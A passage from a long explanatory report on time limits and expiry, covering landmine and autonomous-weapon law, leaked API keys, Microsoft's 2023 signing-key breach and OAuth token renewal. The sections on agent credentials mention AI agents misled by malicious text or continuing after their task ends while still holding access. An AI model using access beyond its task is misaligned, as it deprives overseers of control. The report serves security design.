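This reply is strongest against the idea that harm before expiry is tolerable, and better timers would not answer it. An American planner can respond that artillery shells also kill bystanders and that the law requires warnings and other precautions for both shells and mines. But a gunner chooses when each shell lands, whereas a mine explodes when somebody triggers it, perhaps days after the soldiers who laid it last looked at the road.

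Five of Russia's neighbours have left the Convention, all citing Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals in December 2025, with Finland and Poland due to follow. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) gives 20 February 2026 as the date on which Poland, the last of the five, ceased to be a member. The remaining members expressed "regret" at their annual meeting. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, called that wording too weak.

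Ukraine instead declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the Convention. The other members rejected this, because the Convention has no provision for suspension and does not let a state withdraw while it is at war. The Convention therefore still forbids Ukraine to use the mines the United States sent, even though their timers and batteries meet Washington's definition of non-persistent.

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 casualties in 2025, the highest annual total since 2020, and says that new use, production and acquisition of anti-personnel mines contributed to this total. The total also includes victims of other explosives left over from war, so it cannot be used to measure how much expiry helps.

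Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing mines again. Amended Protocol II would not require all the new mines to expire, since it still allows persistent ones inside a guarded perimeter.

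## Time limits on loitering munitions and autonomous weapons

A loitering munition is an armed aircraft that waits in the air for a target and destroys itself in the attack. The first ones, in the 1980s, were designed to attack air-defence radars. A radar crew could defeat an ordinary radar-seeking missile by switching off the radar, so designers built weapons that circled until the crew switched it on again. Armada International's *Weapons That Watch and Wait* describes Israel's Harpy, which flies to an area programmed before launch and searches it for radars.

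Some people call loitering munitions airborne landmines, because both wait for something their sensors can detect. Armada International calls the comparison simplistic, partly because an operator can recall a loitering munition or abort its attack until the final strike. But the operator needs a working radio link to do either. If an enemy jams the link, the operator can't stop a munition that picks its own targets, and unlike a mine, it can move around to search for them.

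### Whether mine law applies

Amended Protocol II defines a mine as a munition that is on or near the ground and designed to be set off by a victim, so a loitering munition circling at 300 metres does not meet the definition. Its fuse may detonate it on contact with a vehicle, but an anti-tank missile's fuse does the same, and a missile in flight is not considered a mine.

If the munition then crashes in a field with a live warhead, it may explode if a farmer lifts it. It is still not a mine, because its designers did not intend that. It falls instead under the CCW's Protocol V, a 2003 agreement on explosive remnants of war. Protocol V obliges the party in control of the ground to clear such remnants after active hostilities end. It encourages states to make munitions more reliable but does not require any munition to destroy itself.

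Protocol V defines unexploded ordnance as munitions that "should have exploded but failed to do so". Read literally, this definition excludes a munition that made its own warhead safe and came down as designed. The Protocol's other category, abandoned ordnance, covers only munitions that nobody used in the fighting. Any government would want to clear a munition that disarmed itself anyway, but the Protocol's duty to clear fits it less well than one that failed to explode.

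A drone that lands beside a road, stops its motors and explodes when a magnetic sensor detects a truck meets the definition of a mine while it waits, however it got there. The rules on remotely delivered mines probably apply too, since the Protocol's list of delivery methods includes "similar means". If they do, a drone that targets vehicles needs an expiry mechanism only "to the extent feasible", while one that targets people is subject to the 30-day and 120-day limits. Members of the Ottawa Convention may not use the kind that targets people at all.

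If an operator instead watches through the drone's camera and fires the charge by radio, the drone is not a mine, because the truck's presence no longer sets off the charge. It is also not one of the Protocol's "other devices", which include remote-controlled charges only if somebody places them by hand. A software setting can therefore determine which law governs the drone, and an inspector could not see the difference from outside. If the software switches to the sensor whenever the radio link fails, the drone is a mine by design, even while the link works.

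No treaty requires loitering munitions as a class to self-destruct. Mine law covers the few that land and wait, while only the general rules on attacks and the clearance duties of Protocol V apply to the rest.

### When the battery runs out

A loitering munition can stay in the air only for hours, so it may seem to need no expiry rule. In a 2023 post on the Red Cross's law and policy blog, the scholars Bode and Watts put the endurance of anti-personnel types at between 15 minutes and six hours. Armada International gives 6 to 12 hours for the largest types. A scatterable mine, by comparison, can stay active for 15 days.

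An empty battery or fuel tank ends the flight passively, but it does not necessarily make the warhead safe. Some fuses contain a crystal that generates current on impact, so they work just as well when the motor battery is flat. The aircraft also comes down somewhere nobody chose. Bode and Watts give ranges of up to 50 kilometres for anti-personnel types, and a circle of that radius covers nearly 7,900 square kilometres.

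Designers can choose a better ending, but each choice depends on something that may have failed by then.

| Ending | What must still work | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Return and land | Navigation, motor, enough battery | A whole munition in its owner's hands |
| Self-destruct in the air | Timer, power, detonator | Fragments, which fall on whatever is below |
| Make the warhead safe and come down | The fuse's safety mechanism | An intact warhead that somebody has to clear |
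| Fly until the battery is empty | Nothing | A warhead that may still be live |

Returning is the cleanest way to end a flight, but it uses up flying time. The Polish Warmate flies at about 80 kilometres an hour and has an operational radius of 30 kilometres, so flying that far and back takes about 45 minutes. A munition with the same speed and only 45 minutes of endurance would have no time to search for a target at that range. Armada International reports that recovery, usually by parachute, is an option mainly for the most expensive types.

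There is little evidence of how often these endings fail. Armada International reports that some of the KYB munitions Russia used in Ukraine failed to detonate and that air defences or electronic warfare brought down others, but it gives no numbers from which to calculate a failure rate. Munitions brought down by jamming may matter as much to a clearance team as duds, since one that goes off course can land intact.

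A time limit can also push operators toward worse targets. A reader commenting on the article by Bode and Watts notes that if a munition can't be recovered, its operator must find a target before its endurance runs out or let it destroy itself. Letting it do so wastes an expensive weapon and looks like bad planning, so the operator may settle for a doubtful or even illegal target. The reader gives no examples, but the incentive is plausible. Munitions that can return would relieve this pressure. A mine that expires after four hours doesn't create it, because nobody has to choose the mine's target. Where software chooses the target, its designers must ensure it doesn't accept weaker evidence as the battery drains.

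### What a lost link means

Most manufacturers describe their munitions as having a "human in the loop". According to Bode and Watts, this typically means that an operator monitors the munition through a two-way link and must authorize the attack. This design has a fail-safe default in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, because the munition has no permission to attack until somebody gives it. If an enemy jams the link, no approval can arrive, and the munition's authority ends even though it is still flying.

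An autonomous mode reverses this. The operator gives permission once, before launch, and the munition continues if it receives no further signal. Bode and Watts report that STM, the Turkish maker of the Kargu-2, advertised it as having both autonomous and manual modes. After a United Nations panel appeared to report that forces in Libya had used it to attack people autonomously, STM replied that the operator fully performs the Kargu-2's missions. An army that expects jamming has good reason to want the autonomous mode, because a munition that needs approval can't attack without a link. The weapons most likely to be out of contact therefore most need a built-in time limit.

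Since 2012, US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, has required autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. The January 2023 version added a geographic limit. A weapon that cannot finish within these limits must end the engagement or obtain further operator input before continuing.

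Suppose a commander gives a munition 20 minutes to find and destroy a rocket launcher inside a marked area, and it finds nothing in that time. The operator can allow another ten minutes if the communications link works. If the link is down, the munition has to treat the lack of an answer as a refusal and stop, just as a well-designed relying party refuses a credential when it cannot reach the issuer.

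A time limit needs only the munition's own clock, so it still works if jamming disrupts the navigation that an area limit depends on. The timer then also limits how far the munition can stray. At 80 kilometres an hour in still air, a munition with ten minutes left can travel about 13 kilometres.

The directive sets no maximum time, so a six-hour search complies if the commander intended one. It requires the weapon to end the engagement but not to make its warhead safe, so a munition that stops searching after 20 minutes and crashes with a live warhead also complies. Unmanned weapons that may attack only operator-selected targets must not select new ones if they lose communications. The directive is national policy, so the department can rewrite it, and it does not bind other countries' forces.

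### The "and/or" in the Geneva text

Diplomats in Geneva have discussed similar limits for all armies in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarizes the group's 2023 report, which called on states to limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. The group's chair then developed a fuller draft. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, lists measures by which states "should" keep human judgement and control over these weapons. Four of them bear on expiry:

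- States should limit the scale of an operation, including its duration, its geographical scope and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously.
- The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention.
- States should ensure that the weapon "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" has a self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralization mechanism.
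- States should limit the weapon's operation to a defined perimeter.

The draft takes the names of the three mechanisms from mine law but none of the numerical limits. It does not define "timely", set a maximum lifetime or specify how often a mechanism may fail.

"And/or" means that a weapon may have a way for an operator to deactivate it, an automatic mechanism, or both. Suppose an army launches a munition at noon with six hours of battery, for a mission expected to last two hours. At 13:00 the two sides agree to a ceasefire, and the commander orders the munition to stop.

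| Design | Link works | Enemy jams the link from 12:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Deactivation by command only | Stops at 13:00 | Searches until the battery is empty at 18:00 |
| Two-hour timer only | Stops at 14:00 | Stops at 14:00 |
| Both | Stops at 13:00 | Stops at 14:00 |

The munition in the first row could attack for five hours after the ceasefire, and its design would still satisfy the third measure. The first measure does not close this gap, because it calls for a limit on duration without specifying what enforces it. A commander can set a limit by writing "recall at 14:00" in the mission order, but the recall needs the same link that the enemy has jammed. Like the scheduled job that removes an agent's administrator rights, the order works only if a later action succeeds.

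If a weapon has a timer and the end time is one of its mission parameters, the measure on mission parameters bars the weapon from postponing that time on its own, much as an agent cannot alter the expiry date in a signed token.

There is a fair argument for "and/or". The draft covers any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, which could include a gun on a warship. A gun that destroyed itself after two hours would endanger its own crew, and a sailor can switch it off by hand. Self-destruction over a town may also be worse than letting a munition fly home. These reasons justify different endings for different weapons, but not relying on a radio command to stop a weapon that flies beyond its operator's reach. A clause limited to such weapons could require the attack to end automatically and let the designer choose whether the weapon returns,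 self-destructs or makes its warhead safe.

### What survived in September

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, the last day of its three-year mandate. The text was still unfinished that evening, so the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice for continuing a meeting past its deadline.

The adopted report describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that operate together and is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without an operator's intervention. In a United Nations transcript, the chair explains that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, so a munition with both manual and autonomous modes counts even if its owner uses only the manual one. So does a weapon that selects its own targets within a class, as Harpy does with radars. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing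 Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. Under the looser wording, one sensor may find a target, another system confirm it and a munition attack it, and the machines involved may change with the circumstances. A time limit on the sensor would achieve little if the munition could get its targets from elsewhere, so the limit has to apply to the munition.

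The rule against changing mission parameters seems to remain in the text. On the final evening, Türkiye recorded its understanding that paragraph 36(d) still allows autonomous functions within parameters that a human has authorized. The limits on duration probably remain as well. The day before, the chair described part of the paragraph on human control as essentially following the 2023 report, which contained those limits (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

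It is less clear what happened to the "and/or" clause. The chair's list of the main changes on 3 September does not mention deactivation or self-destruction, so the clause may have stayed unchanged or may already have been removed. The draft lost other provisions. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC objected that the July version no longer restricted these weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. On 3 September the chair also removed a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the law. Austria later complained, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

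The restriction on targets matters for time limits because some targets gain or lose military status faster than others. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers before returning to civilian use. A two-hour limit would not protect civilian passengers if the bus changed use after 20 minutes, whereas a tank would still be a military target after two hours. The ICRC also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". Mine law defines an anti-personnel mine in nearly the same words, and the proposed ban, like the Ottawa Convention's, would make no exception for weapons that expire.

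None of the adopted measures is binding. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations and does not require constant human control over a weapon. It also said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged that the report did not reflect all the progress the group had made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

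### The November Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026, was to decide whether to start those negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 states that accepted the group's work as a basis for negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft treaty within a year. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) describes a slower plan from Peru's ambassador, with 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028.

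Russia and the United States held that existing law was enough, as ThePrint had reported in March. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that human control was important but that each state should decide its form and methods. On that view, each army would decide whether its munitions need a timer. States had similarly left the reliability of anti-vehicle mines to national discretion in the 2006 draft. China supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to all. The United Kingdom also wanted the work to stay in the CCW and build on the September consensus, but did not call for a treaty.

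The conference works by consensus, so any of the 128 parties can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed through the last night. The proposed "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2:00 on 21 November, a weaker version still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain open.

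Governments and campaigners disagree about the value of the mandate. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry as calling it a significant step forward. Campaigners called it the lowest common denominator. *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the instrument may carry no legal obligations. On time limits, the campaigners have the better case so far, because the mandate commits nobody to a maximum duration or an automatic ending.

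Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to seek them outside the CCW. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did that in the 1990s and got the Ottawa Convention, which Russia, China and the United States never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could require every loitering munition to carry a timer, but it would not bind states that didn't join.

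## Credentials that worked after they should have ended

A credential can outlast its purpose because nobody gave it an end date, or because nothing enforced the date it had. A credential with no end date keeps working, as designed, until its owner revokes it, much as a persistent mine stays live until somebody clears it. An unenforced date is harder to notice, because the owner believes access has ended.

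### Keys with no end date

Many services identify a program by an API key, a long string that the program sends with each request. Unlike most OAuth tokens, these keys commonly work until somebody deletes them. Programmers often paste them into code and then publish the code by mistake.

Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) counts leaked credentials that still worked. The company searched a copy of 224 million public projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In late July 2026 it presented each suspected credential to the service that had issued it, and the services accepted 543,699 of them. Half had been public for at least 784 days, judging by when the file containing them last changed. The oldest dated from 2009.

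The copy was complete by 7 August 2025, so each of these credentials was at least 354 days old when the company tested it. Any shorter enforced lifetime, such as the 245 days of Bertocci's sample token, would have ended them all by then.

Truffle Security sells software that finds leaked keys, so it benefits from alarming figures, but its test is simple and hard to bias. A greater limitation is that it counted only credentials that still worked, so its results don't show what share of leaked keys remain valid. The same problem affects its finding that leaks are becoming more frequent, which rests on 11.62 working credentials per million files last changed in 2025, against 3.72 for 2014. Owners have had eleven more years to revoke the 2014 keys, so some of that rise would appear even if programmers had leaked keys at a constant rate.

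Measuring survival means retesting the same keys over time. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), from another company that sells detection tools, does this for keys that worked when they leaked in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% a year later. GitGuardian also gives figures for later leaks:

| Year of leak | Still valid when retested |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
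| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

Owners who revoke a leaked key seem to do so early. Roughly one in twelve of the surviving 2022 keys stopped working during 2025. At that rate, half of the rest would still work eight years later. GitGuardian does not say how many keys it retested, so the margin of error is unknown.

Truffle Security published *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* alongside a new product. The study covers only keys issued by Amazon Web Services (AWS). In August 2026 the company retested 10,616 keys that had leaked over the previous four years and had worked when first found, and 88% still worked. It could read the creation date for 2,903 of the working keys, and their median age was five years. In 86% of those cases the user had no newer key, so nobody had begun to replace the old one.

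AWS already knew that some of these keys were public. It had restricted 929 of the 7,590 ordinary user accounts whose leaked keys still worked, and 112 of those restrictions were of a type it stopped applying in 2023. The restrictions limit what a thief can do but leave the key valid. According to Techzine, AWS says it warns customers and can restrict an exposed key without immediately disrupting their systems, but customers must replace their own keys.

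Many leaked keys give access to nothing of value. Among the accounts whose bills Truffle Security could read, median spending in July 2026 was three cents, which suggests that many were abandoned experiments. But 768 of the working keys gave full control of a company's AWS account.

### What owners did when told

*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), a university study, tested whether owners act once they know their keys are exposed. It examined about 10 million websites as a browser would load them and found 1,748 working keys to 14 services, exposed for an average of 12 months. One key belonged to a bank that regulators consider critical to the world's financial system and gave the highest level of access to several of the bank's AWS services.

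The researchers emailed the site owners, suggested removing and revoking the keys, and then kept checking.

| | Before the emails | After 14 days | After 172 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys still visible on websites | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
| Keys still working | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

The two rows start from different totals, probably because some services blocked the researchers' checks. Within two weeks, owners had removed half of the visible keys but revoked only about a quarter of the working ones. Removing a key from a page doesn't stop people who have already copied it from using it. Some keys later reappeared, which Demir and colleagues attribute to accidental republication. After almost six months, 56% of the keys that had worked at the start still worked.

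Ignorance therefore explains only part of the problem. GitGuardian points out that owners may have copied one key into build systems, software packages and several projects, and that they put off replacing it because something might break. The company also analysed data that malware had stolen from 6,943 computers in 2025, and found each working credential in about eight places on the same machine. All the copies of a permanent key stay valid until the owner acts, whereas an enforced end date disables them even if the owner does nothing.

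### Keys that AI agents hold

A configuration file holds the connection details for tools that an agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). GitGuardian found 24,008 different credentials in such files on public GitHub in 2025, of which 2,117 worked when it found them. Some popular setup guides instruct users to put the key directly in the file. MCP's OAuth rules give little protection in that case, because the agent's own token may expire after an hour while the tool still holds a permanent password to the database behind it.

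Working credentials also remain in packaged software and public AI training data. Binarly's *Containers Don't Keep Secrets* (2026) reports 199 working credentials on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software, 81 of them for AI services. Two GitHub tokens with no expiry date were inside development packages for Apache projects. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 public AI training datasets, where a key can remain after its owner has deleted the original.

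These counts show that people give agents permanent keys and then publish them, but none tracks those keys over time. The keys probably last about as long as other leaked ones, since the same owners would have to revoke them, though nobody has measured this.

### Protocols that leave the lifetime open

Agents also need credentials to deal with each other. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) compares three protocols for this. None firmly guarantees that access will be short-lived.

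Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) uses OAuth tokens but does not enforce an expiry time, so some tokens remain valid for hours. Someone who steals one from a travel agent program could repeat a hotel booking long after the user has finished. The Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) recommends short-lived tokens but does not require them. In CORAL, which combines messaging with payments on a blockchain, tokens expire after 24 hours by default, but session identifiers can last longer unless someone revokes them.

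Louck and colleagues ran attacks against working versions of CORAL and ACP, but they drew their conclusions about token lifetimes from the protocols' designs and earlier studies. Those conclusions therefore describe what the protocols permitted in late 2025. A careful company could still issue five-minute tokens under any of the three protocols, but one that issued long-lived tokens under A2A would have little other protection, because an agent may keep accepting a token it has cached, and there is no central signal that the permission has ended.

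### A signing key due to retire in 2021

An unenforced expiry date caused far more harm at Microsoft. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, broke into email accounts at 22 organizations and more than 500 related personal accounts. Its victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts, traces the intrusion to a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016.

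Microsoft used this key to sign tokens for consumer email accounts. The group could forge tokens with any expiry date, so checking the dates would not have helped. Retiring the key in March 2021, as Microsoft had planned, would have helped.

The plan depended on staff, because the consumer system had no automatic way to replace or deactivate old keys. Microsoft had automated this for business accounts and intended to do the same for consumer accounts, but had not yet done so. In 2021, after a major cloud outage that it linked to the manual process, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It also told the Cyber Safety Review Board that difficulties in strengthening the consumer key systems had delayed this key's removal. No alarm warned anyone that a key was too old. The key would stop working only when somebody removed it, so March 2021 was strictly the date of a planned revocation.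 Nobody removed it, and services still accepted it 27 months later.

Microsoft does not know how the group obtained the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, and in September 2023 it said the probable source was a file saved during a software crash. It later acknowledged that it had found no such file containing the key. The group had also been inside Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. No direct evidence connects that break-in to the theft, but if the group took the key then, it would already have been useless had Microsoft retired it on schedule.

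### Why the mail service accepted forged tokens

The 2016 key should have worked only for consumer mailboxes. Microsoft ran separate identity systems for consumers and organizations, each with its own signing keys. Customers wanted to look up the current keys for both in one place, so Microsoft provided a combined list. But Microsoft did not adequately update the libraries that its own services and its partners used to check tokens, and those libraries did not distinguish between the two kinds of key. When Exchange Online, the company's cloud email service, received a forged token, it matched the signature to a key on the list and gave access to the organization's mailbox.

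Either of two ordinary precautions would have protected the State Department. If Microsoft had retired the key, the signature would have been invalid everywhere. If the libraries had distinguished between the two kinds of key, the group could have reached only consumer accounts.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion when it noticed unusual access to its mail on 15 and 16 June 2023. It had built an alert that helped, using a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium licence. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or compromised devices, and realized on 26 June that the group was forging tokens.

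### What Microsoft changed

According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft revoked the key between 24 June and 3 July and cleared cached data in other systems so that credentials derived from the key would stop working. It changed how Exchange Online accepted tokens and corrected the libraries that had confused the two kinds of key. It also improved its monitoring and replaced its other signing keys with new ones issued from the business system, which it considered safer.

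The group kept trying to use the revoked key. No legitimate system still signed with it, so every attempt was hostile, which helped Microsoft identify the accounts the group had targeted. Services that discard requests with expired credentials without logging them lose this kind of evidence.

The Board recommended that cloud companies replace signing keys automatically and often, such as monthly. It also recommended that they record each token they issue, as Google does where it can, and refuse any token missing from the record. This check would stop a forged token even if the key were current, but it does not work when an outside company's service relies on the cloud provider's login system. Writing as a Board member, Joyce (2024) credited Microsoft in *Cyber Safety Review Board* with significant effort to improve its security and noted its wider programme, the Secure Future Initiative.

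### Connections that outlast their tokens

A service can also check a token only when a session starts. Argo CD, a tool for deploying software, lets staff run commands in a browser-based terminal. Until a fix in 2023, a terminal opened with a valid token kept accepting commands after the token expired. The fixed versions check the token again while the terminal is in use.

GitLab, a system for storing and managing code, fixed a similar fault with revocation in 2025. According to the published vulnerability record, CVE-2025-1198, a long-lived connection could keep delivering data to someone whose token had been revoked. Louck and colleagues describe the fault more broadly, as a case of tokens that persisted indefinitely. Both faults break Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that a service must check every request.

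### One dud or every token

A service that doesn't check expiry dates accepts every expired token issued for it, whereas a failed timer leaves only one mine live. If a service issues 10,000 five-minute tokens a day, about 35 are valid at any moment. If it stopped checking dates, after a year it would accept all 3.65 million tokens issued in that time, even if their stated lifetime were cut to one minute.

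When a system accepts expired tokens, the danger depends on how many of them somebody has kept, in a log file or a thief's collection. If nobody has kept any, the fault does no harm and may go unnoticed for years. Mines can also fail together, as when the Army suspended a whole production lot of ADAM mines, but each live mine threatens only the people who come near it, while someone with an old token can use it from anywhere.

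Leaked permanent keys are more like a field of persistent mines, because their owners have to revoke them one at a time.

### Testing for both faults

Testers can judge a batch of mines from a sample because the mines are alike, but a sample of services is much less informative because services differ. If one of 200 services skips the date check, a tester who picks 20 at random has a 10% chance of including it. Testers therefore need a complete list of the services that accept an issuer's tokens. A shared library makes it easier to spread a correct check, as the Board recommended, but a mistake in the library can affect every service that uses it.

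Testing a service with an expired token is not enough. The review found no fault in how Exchange Online checked dates, so the service might have rejected an expired token and still accepted forged ones. A fuller set of tests would cover the other failures described here.

| What the tester presents | Fault that acceptance would reveal |
|---|---|
| A token past its date and any clock tolerance | The service does not enforce the date |
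| A token with no date | A forgotten date gives permanent access |
| An in-date token signed with a retired key | The key's retirement has not taken effect |
| An in-date token signed with another system's key | The service confuses one set of keys with another |
| A new command on a connection opened before expiry | The service checks only at the start |

Each test needs a matching token that the service should accept. Otherwise a wrong permission or a network fault might cause a refusal, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the date check works. For the retired-key test, an administrator can sign a token with a distant expiry date for an empty account before retiring the key, and keep that token instead of the key. Testers also need to repeat all the tests whenever a library or a list of keys changes, since Microsoft's fault arose from such a change.

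None of this finds a key that never expires, because a service that accepts one is behaving correctly. The owner needs an inventory that records when each key was created and an alarm for any key that exceeds a maximum age. AWS lets customers list their keys by creation date. Microsoft had no alarm for old consumer signing keys in 2021.

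## Renewal, and what remains after a grant lapses

Renewal extends a function or a permission past its original end, either by resetting a timer or by issuing a replacement. A service can enforce every expiry date correctly and still admit the same agent for years if the agent gets a new token each time the old one expires. An agent that automatically renews a five-minute token uses 288 a day. If its right to renew ends at time R and each token lasts L, its access ends no later than R + L. If nobody has set R, the access has no end date, however short L is.

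Short-lived tokens still help when renewal is automatic. If an operator withdraws the right to renew, access ends within five minutes, and a network failure that cuts the agent off from the issuer has the same effect. But automatic renewal removes the protection against people who forget to revoke access, because access then continues unless somebody acts, as it does with a permanent key.

### How a refresh token works

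Hardt's 2012 standard describes the usual cycle. After the user consents, the issuer gives the client, meaning the program that acts for the user, an access token and a refresh token. The client sends the access token to the relying party until the relying party refuses it. The client then sends the refresh token to the issuer and receives a new access token, sometimes with a new refresh token. Since the refresh token never goes to the relying party, a break-in there can't expose it. The new access token can't carry more permissions than the old one, but it may carry fewer.

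The IETF, which publishes the OAuth standards, warned in its January 2025 security guidance that refresh tokens are attractive targets for theft. Each token carries all the access the user granted the client, and anyone who can use it can keep obtaining access tokens.

One safeguard is to bind the refresh token to a single client. A program on a company's own server can keep a secret, and the issuer demands that secret along with the refresh token. A thief who has only the token can't use it, but one who breaks into the server may find both. A phone app can't keep a shared secret, because anyone can take the software apart. For such clients, the IETF requires the issuer to either tie the refresh token cryptographically to one installed copy or rotate it.

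With rotation, each renewal also replaces the refresh token and cancels the old one. Suppose a thief copies an agent's refresh token and uses it first, receiving a replacement. The agent then presents the original, which the issuer has already cancelled. The issuer can't tell which of the two is the thief, so it revokes the replacement as well, and the agent has to ask the user for consent again. *Refresh Tokens*, a guide for developers, adds that the issuer can revoke the related access tokens at the same time. A relying party that checks tokens locally may still accept the thief's last access token until it expires.

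The alarm goes off only if both the agent and the thief try to renew. If the user stopped using the agent months ago, a thief with the agent's refresh token can renew without setting off the alarm.

The IETF recommends that a refresh token expire after a period without use, which removes forgotten tokens but not one that a thief uses every day. An absolute limit ends the right to renew on a fixed date, however often the token is used. IETF's *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (2025), an earlier version of Watson's draft, forbids a refresh token from outlasting the user's consent.

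IETF's *OAuth RT/Consent Expiration* (2025), an even earlier version, gives the example of a 30-day consent under which the client must exchange its refresh token at least every seven days. An agent that renews on days 7, 14, 21 and 28 would receive a last refresh token valid for only two days, and on day 30 the user would have to decide again. The same version lets an issuer return an arbitrary large number, such as 315,569,520 seconds (ten years), instead of leaving the limit out, so a stated end date doesn't guarantee a useful limit.

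### A mine with three resets

Soldiers can renew some mines too. The American Modular Pack Mine System has a radio receiver, which artillery-fired mines lack. A Federation of American Scientists fact sheet describes the system as a suitcase-shaped dispenser that throws 17 anti-tank and four anti-personnel mines about 35 metres. The mines self-destruct after four hours unless soldiers reset their timers by radio, which they can do up to three times.

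The fact sheet gives the mines' longest possible life as 16 hours, but the Army's mine-warfare manual gives about 13. Sixteen hours is four full periods of four hours, so soldiers would have to reset the mines at the very end of each period. Many would already have self-destructed by then, because they start to do so after 3 hours 12 minutes. If soldiers reset them at three hours each time, the total is 3 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 13 hours. According to the manual, the same remote control can also make the mines self-destruct early.

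The limit of three resets is built into the mine, so a commander can't order a fourth. If a reset signal is lost, the minefield expires early. By contrast, software renews an access token automatically, and the OAuth standard sets no maximum number of renewals. A five-minute token limited to three renewals, like the mine, would expire within 20 minutes.

Even the mines' time limit applies only to the 21 mines from one dispenser. A unit that wants the road closed for longer can set out another, just as an agent whose grant has ended can request a new one.

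### When an agent requests its own next grant

At each renewal, an issuer may check only that the refresh token is valid and that the right client presented it. An agent misled by malicious text passes both checks, and so does one that carries on after finishing its task. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, illustrates the second case with an auditor asking about an agent that read customer data on day 45, although its task had ended on day 10 and the employee had left on day 30. The agent still had access because its token lasted 90 days, even though the task no longer justified it. Kolhe, who works for Okta, a seller of identity software, argues for short-lived credentials that renew only while the circumstances still justify them. In the example, a daily renewal that required the task to be open would have ended the access by day 11.

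That solution works only if the issuer learns that the task has ended. If the agent reports on its own progress, the issuer has only the agent's word that it needs more time. Records that the agent can't change, such as a support ticket that a person closes or the company's staff list, are better evidence. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that targets "lingering authority", meaning a permission that stays valid after its subtask has ended. PORTICO issues time-limited tokens and withdraws them when the subtask is complete. If the withdrawal fails, the token still expires, provided the agent can't renew it by itself.

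A person asked to approve a renewal every five minutes would get 96 requests in an eight-hour day, and would probably stop reading them after approving the first 50. It makes more sense for software to renew the short token and for a person to decide whether to extend the absolute limit, as the user does at the end of a 30-day consent.

The issuer can also renew a credential with fewer permissions than the agent had before. In Tallam's design, a policy engine can allow or refuse a request, but it can also narrow the agent's permissions, pause the agent or refer the request to a person. An agent that needed write access to repair a database table could keep only read access while it checks the result.

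### The theft of the Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. It passes visitors' details to the companies' Salesforce accounts, which hold their customer records, so Drift's owner, Salesloft, held tokens for those accounts. In August 2025 thieves used the tokens to copy data from the accounts.

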